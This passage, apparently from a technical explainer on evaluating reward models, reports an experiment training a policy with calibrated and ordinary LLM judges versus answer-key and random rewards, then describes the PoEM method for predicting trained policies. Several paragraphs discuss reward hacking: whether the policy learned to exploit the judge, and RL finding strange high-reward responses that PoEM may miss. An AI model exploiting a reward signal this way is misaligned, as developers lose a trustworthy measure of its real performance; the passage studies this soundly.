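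Each of the 100 training steps produced 256 responses. The researchers recorded whether each was correct but did not use this information in training, so they could compare reward and truth on all 25,600 responses as the policy changed. They repeated the run with an uncalibrated architecture's closest equivalent, an ordinary judge built on the same language model and adjusted with the same labels. Other runs used the answer key or random rewards:

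| Reward | Average calibration error during training | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

The random reward is a control, because some models improve at maths after almost any reinforcement learning. It had no significant effect here, so the gain of 4.6 points came from the judge. The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the judge.

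The calibrated judge had half the calibration error of the ordinary one, but the policy trained with it was more accurate by just 1.3 points, which is within the noise. Reward equivalence may partly explain this. The version of GRPO used in the experiment subtracts the average reward for each prompt, so a judge that scores every answer to a prompt 0.1 too high trains the policy exactly as well as a perfect one. That shift still counts toward the judge's calibration error. In addition, 57% of the groups of eight responses were all correct or all wrong, and neither judge could provide a useful training signal for those groups.

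The judge did worse in a run on problems that the model usually failed. Its average probability was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. It gave correct answers an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with a gap of 1 for the answer key. The policy trained with the judge scored 74.1% and the one trained with the answer key scored 75.3%, though this difference is not significant either. A judge can pass a test on ordinary problems and still be unreliable on hard ones, where better answers matter most.

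Which of two reward models looked better also depended on the choice of reference. On RewardBench 2, a conventional reward model chose correctly 89% of the time and the calibrated judge 85%. On PPE's checkable questions, the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one with probability 0.81, but the conventional model did so with probability only 0.71. But this second test compares answers across prompts, so it penalises the conventional model for shifts in score between prompts that would not affect training.

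Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, and each result comes from a single training run. Their method is still the most direct measurement available for a changing policy, but it requires an answer key, so it cannot show how the judge would behave on essays or advice. Even among checkable tasks, a judge that is reliable on one may not be reliable on another. When this judge scored a piece of code above 0.9, the code was correct only 74% of the time.

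### Predicting the trained policy with PoEM

Even without a ground-truth reward, an evaluator can predict the policy that training on a new reward would produce. In September 2026, Hamidieh and colleagues introduced PoEM (Product of Experts Mixing), which makes this prediction by combining policies already trained on other rewards. It needs no further reinforcement learning.

The method starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose policies π₁ and π₂ are optimal for rewards R₁ and R₂, with the same starting model π₀ and the same β. If the new reward is α₁R₁ + α₂R₂, its optimal policy is proportional to

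π₀ × (π₁/π₀)^α₁ × (π₂/π₀)^α₂.

For example, let β be 1 and let the new reward be the sum of two old ones:

| Policy | Scores of A and B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained on the first reward | 0 and 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Trained on the second reward | 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Predicted for the sum | 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The ratios for A are 0.27/0.50 = 0.54 and 0.88/0.50 = 1.76, and their product is 0.95. The product for B is 0.35. Dividing each product by their sum gives 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B, the same result as training directly on the sum of the two rewards.

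In practice the weights α₁ and α₂ are unknown. To estimate them, an evaluator scores a small set of responses with the new reward and subtracts each prompt's average score. A regression then finds the combination of the old policies' log-ratios, log(π₁/π₀) and log(π₂/π₀), that best matches these scores. This doesn't require the old rewards, because β times each log-ratio equals the reward that policy is optimal for, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. To write a response, PoEM combines the policies' probabilities one token at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole responses.

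Hamidieh and colleagues tested the predictions by comparing them with trained policies. When the new reward combined maths accuracy with a length target, the predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and the predicted average length was within 15 tokens. For combinations of learned reward models, PoEM achieved between 78% and 108% of the gain in reward that training produced.

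Policies trained on existing rewards can help predict the effect of training on a new reward, even when the new reward is not a combination of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues found that policies trained on 20 rewards varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. In one test, they used policies trained on five small reward models to predict the effect of training on a larger one from the same family. The prediction matched the gain of the policy trained on the larger model, and was closer to that policy than a second training run with a different random seed was.

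PoEM also computes a coverage score, which indicates when its existing policies are unsuitable. The score is the share of the variation in the new reward that the old log-ratios explain, measured on responses held out from the regression. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a prediction as a failure if it achieved less than half of the gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. By this definition, 3 of 23 predictions with high coverage failed, compared with 15 of 27 with low coverage. But for one set of similar reward models, the predictions achieved more than half of the gain even though coverage was near zero, so no single threshold works in every case.

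An engineer without a trusted reference could use PoEM to see that a new reward would double the length of answers, or that two reward models with different scores would lead to nearly the same policy. The method replaces the training part of a rollout evaluation, but someone still has to decide whether the predicted answers are good.

PoEM may also miss the exploits an evaluator most wants to find. Reinforcement learning can discover a strange response that earns a very high reward, as the agents in Point Maze discovered the false peak in Mirage. PoEM estimates its weights from the responses of existing models, and if none of these contains the exploit, the coverage score can be high while the prediction is wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and have not tested whether PoEM predicts unintended effects. Their language models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion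 parameters, and training larger models for longer would give a policy more opportunity to find such exploits.
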